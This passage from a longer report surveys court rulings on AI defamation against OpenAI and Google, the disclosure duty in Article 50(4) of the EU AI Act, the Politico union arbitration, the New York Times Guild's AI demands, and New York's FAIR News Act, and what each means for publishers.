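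OpenAI won an early American case on AI, Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023, the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia judge dismissed Walters's claim without a trial in May 2025. She found that the editor couldn't reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he had the real court document, from which he soon learned that the summary was false. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had known that the statement was false. Walters had suffered no loss, since the editor never published the claim.

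Most of this reasoning would be little help to a newspaper, because its readers seldom have the underlying documents and expect its articles to be true. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

In Wolf River Electric v. Google, by contrast, customers allegedly believed the false statement. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to an account of its complaint by PPC Land, a marketing news site, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and no court appears to have ruled on liability yet. If Wolf River can prove the lost contracts, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked,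 but it will still have to show that Google was at fault.

American judges let two other cases against Google continue in 2026. In July, Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative, proceed. Neither ruling decided whether Google was liable.

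Keene's case may test a company's legal responsibility for an error once it knows about it. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. In his amended complaint, filed in October, he says that an overview repeated the claim in June 2026 and that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. A company can plausibly say it didn't know about the first false answer, but that defence is much weaker for an answer a year later. Google could still argue that it had tried to stop the error and failed.

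A Munich court has gone further than any of the American courts. On 28 May 2026, it held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that linked two German publishing companies to fraud, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The overviews had apparently confused them with other companies. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle.

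After the companies sent Google a formal legal warning, a search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, according to the court record cited by PPC Land. Google now faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Google's care mattered less than it would have in Georgia, because a German court can order a publisher to stop repeating a false statement without finding the publisher negligent. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google says the case concerns narrow, specific errors, not how AI Overviews work in general. Google plans to appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

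A warning helped OpenAI, but the idea that users already know to be careful did not help Google. A publisher would be unwise to rely on either. Acting on a complaint the same day limits the damage in any country, and a publisher can use records of its tests, checks and reviews as evidence that it took reasonable care.

### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, even if the text harms nobody's reputation. The duty doesn't apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has been through human review or editorial control.

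The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, did not delay it, but gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to comply with a different duty, in Article 50(2), to mark their output so that software can detect it. Publishers don't have to label texts they published before August, but they must label an unreviewed text that a model wrote in July if they published it in September.

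The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in its guidelines of 20 July, including politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic developments that may be a subject of public debate. One of its examples, an AI summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision, is almost identical to the Eastmere case. The rule does not cover ordinary product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or safety.

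For text to count as reviewed under the guidelines, somebody with relevant knowledge must examine its substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Grammar corrections, quick approvals, checks by another AI system and editorial policies that nobody applies don't count. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name or role of whoever holds editorial responsibility, along with contact details.

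This affects how a publisher can combine its checks. In the last section's example, a publisher reviewed the 34 summaries that its checker flagged and released the other 166 unread. Under the guidelines, it would have to label any of those 166 that concerned matters of public interest, however accurate its checker was. But the guidelines set no minimum review time or maximum error rate, so a reviewer who checks a summary properly but misses an error would presumably still meet the requirement.

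The guidelines also treat a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user as unpublished, so Article 50(4) doesn't cover it. Another part of Article 50 still requires a newspaper's chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, but the incentive to have a person check the facts applies only to text for a wider audience. This limit is understandable, since nobody could review every answer, but it leaves the least supervised text outside the rule.

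A publisher that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A publisher can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed the code as adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Under the guidelines, publishers who don't sign may face more requests for information. News organisations can also rely on their existing editorial standards, though a record of who reviewed each text and what they changed would be stronger evidence than a written policy. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently.

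### The Politico arbitration

American journalists have obtained some of the same protections through union contracts. The contract at Politico, a political news company, was ratified by staff in 2024 and requires 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect people's jobs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

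The union complained about two products. "Live Summaries" covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage, without human editing. "Report-Builder", made with the company Capitol AI, generated 500-word reports for subscribers from Politico's journalism, and no editor reviewed them. On 26 November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that both products had broken the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's own account, says he found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports. He accepted that AI was faster, but wrote that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" in accuracy and accountability.

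Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* that Politico's managers had argued that experimental tools were not subject to the editorial standards in the contract. They described Report-Builder as closer to a search engine for Politico's articles than a replacement for journalists. According to Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, users were emphatically told that Report-Builder was still in beta, and the product team fixed some of the errors that journalists reported.

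The comparison to a search engine has some merit for a tool that lists articles. It is less convincing for one that writes a report with a headline and citations, because a subscriber would have to read the cited articles to find a mistake. It doesn't fit the homepage summaries.

In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The ruling binds only Politico and its union. It was based on notice and oversight as well as errors, so a publisher with the same contract could lose a similar case even if its tool were very accurate.

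### The New York Times Guild's demands

Jon Schleuss, who leads the NewsGuild, argues that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. A contract solves that problem. In January 2026, the union at The New York Times proposed a contract section requiring the paper to disclose AI use in stories and letting staff remove their bylines if it didn't. TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks* reports that the union also wanted employees to receive a quarter of the net revenue from licensing Times content to AI companies. Management rejected the proposal.

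The union's complaints became sharper in April, after the paper published work by a freelance book reviewer that contained AI-generated plagiarism. Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) describes a letter in which the union said that publishing AI-generated work, intentionally or not, makes readers lose trust in the paper. The union also wants protection against the use of AI in performance reviews.

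The Times says in its AI principles that journalism remains "a human endeavor", but it wants the flexibility to adopt new tools. That is reasonable, because a contract may last for years and an AI model may be out of date in months. A contract could avoid the problem by requiring a result, such as review by a named person, and leaving the choice of tools open. The Times has also accused the union of slowing the negotiations, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. In August the union was still demanding a contract that requires human oversight, and the two sides don't seem to have announced an agreement since.

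These demands cover jobs and money as well as accuracy. Sharing licensing revenue wouldn't prevent errors, and a rule on bylines would prevent them only indirectly, if the threat of losing a reporter's name made editors more careful. Requiring human review is most likely to reduce errors, provided the reviewers have enough time.

### New York's bill on AI in news

An early version of New York State's FAIR News Act would have required an employee with editorial control to review AI-created news content before publication, according to a New York State Senate announcement. Legislators removed that requirement. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) now requires only a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI has "substantially" created and that people can access in the state.

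The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation without showing that it had harmed anyone. Penalties would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If a court treated every text as a separate offence, 100 unlabelled stories could cost a publisher $496,000.

The bill passed in June by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and as of early December she doesn't seem to have done either. If she signs it, the bill will take effect 60 days later.

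Publishers' and broadcasters' associations oppose the bill, arguing that it conflicts with decades of court decisions against state regulation of the press. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets, adds that the bill never defines "substantially", so editors can't tell whether it covers machine translation or summaries. Large publishers could pay lawyers to decide, but small ones might label everything or stop using AI. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press worries that officials could use their power to seek injunctions as a means of political censorship, according to Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. The unions that support the bill, including the NewsGuild, say it would hold newsrooms to promises they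 have already made.

The objection about vagueness is strong, and the New York bill's only exemption makes the problem worse. Content needs no label if it is eligible for copyright, which in the United States depends on how much of it a person created. An editor might therefore make an AI draft exempt by rewriting it for style without checking any facts, but probably not by spending an hour checking it and finding nothing to change. The European exemption at least rewards editors for checking.

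On 20 November, Hochul vetoed a related bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users about possible inaccuracies (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it applied to all such systems regardless of context, even those producing art and fiction, and might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act covers only news media, but news has especially strong constitutional protection, so the veto is a weak guide to whether she will sign it.
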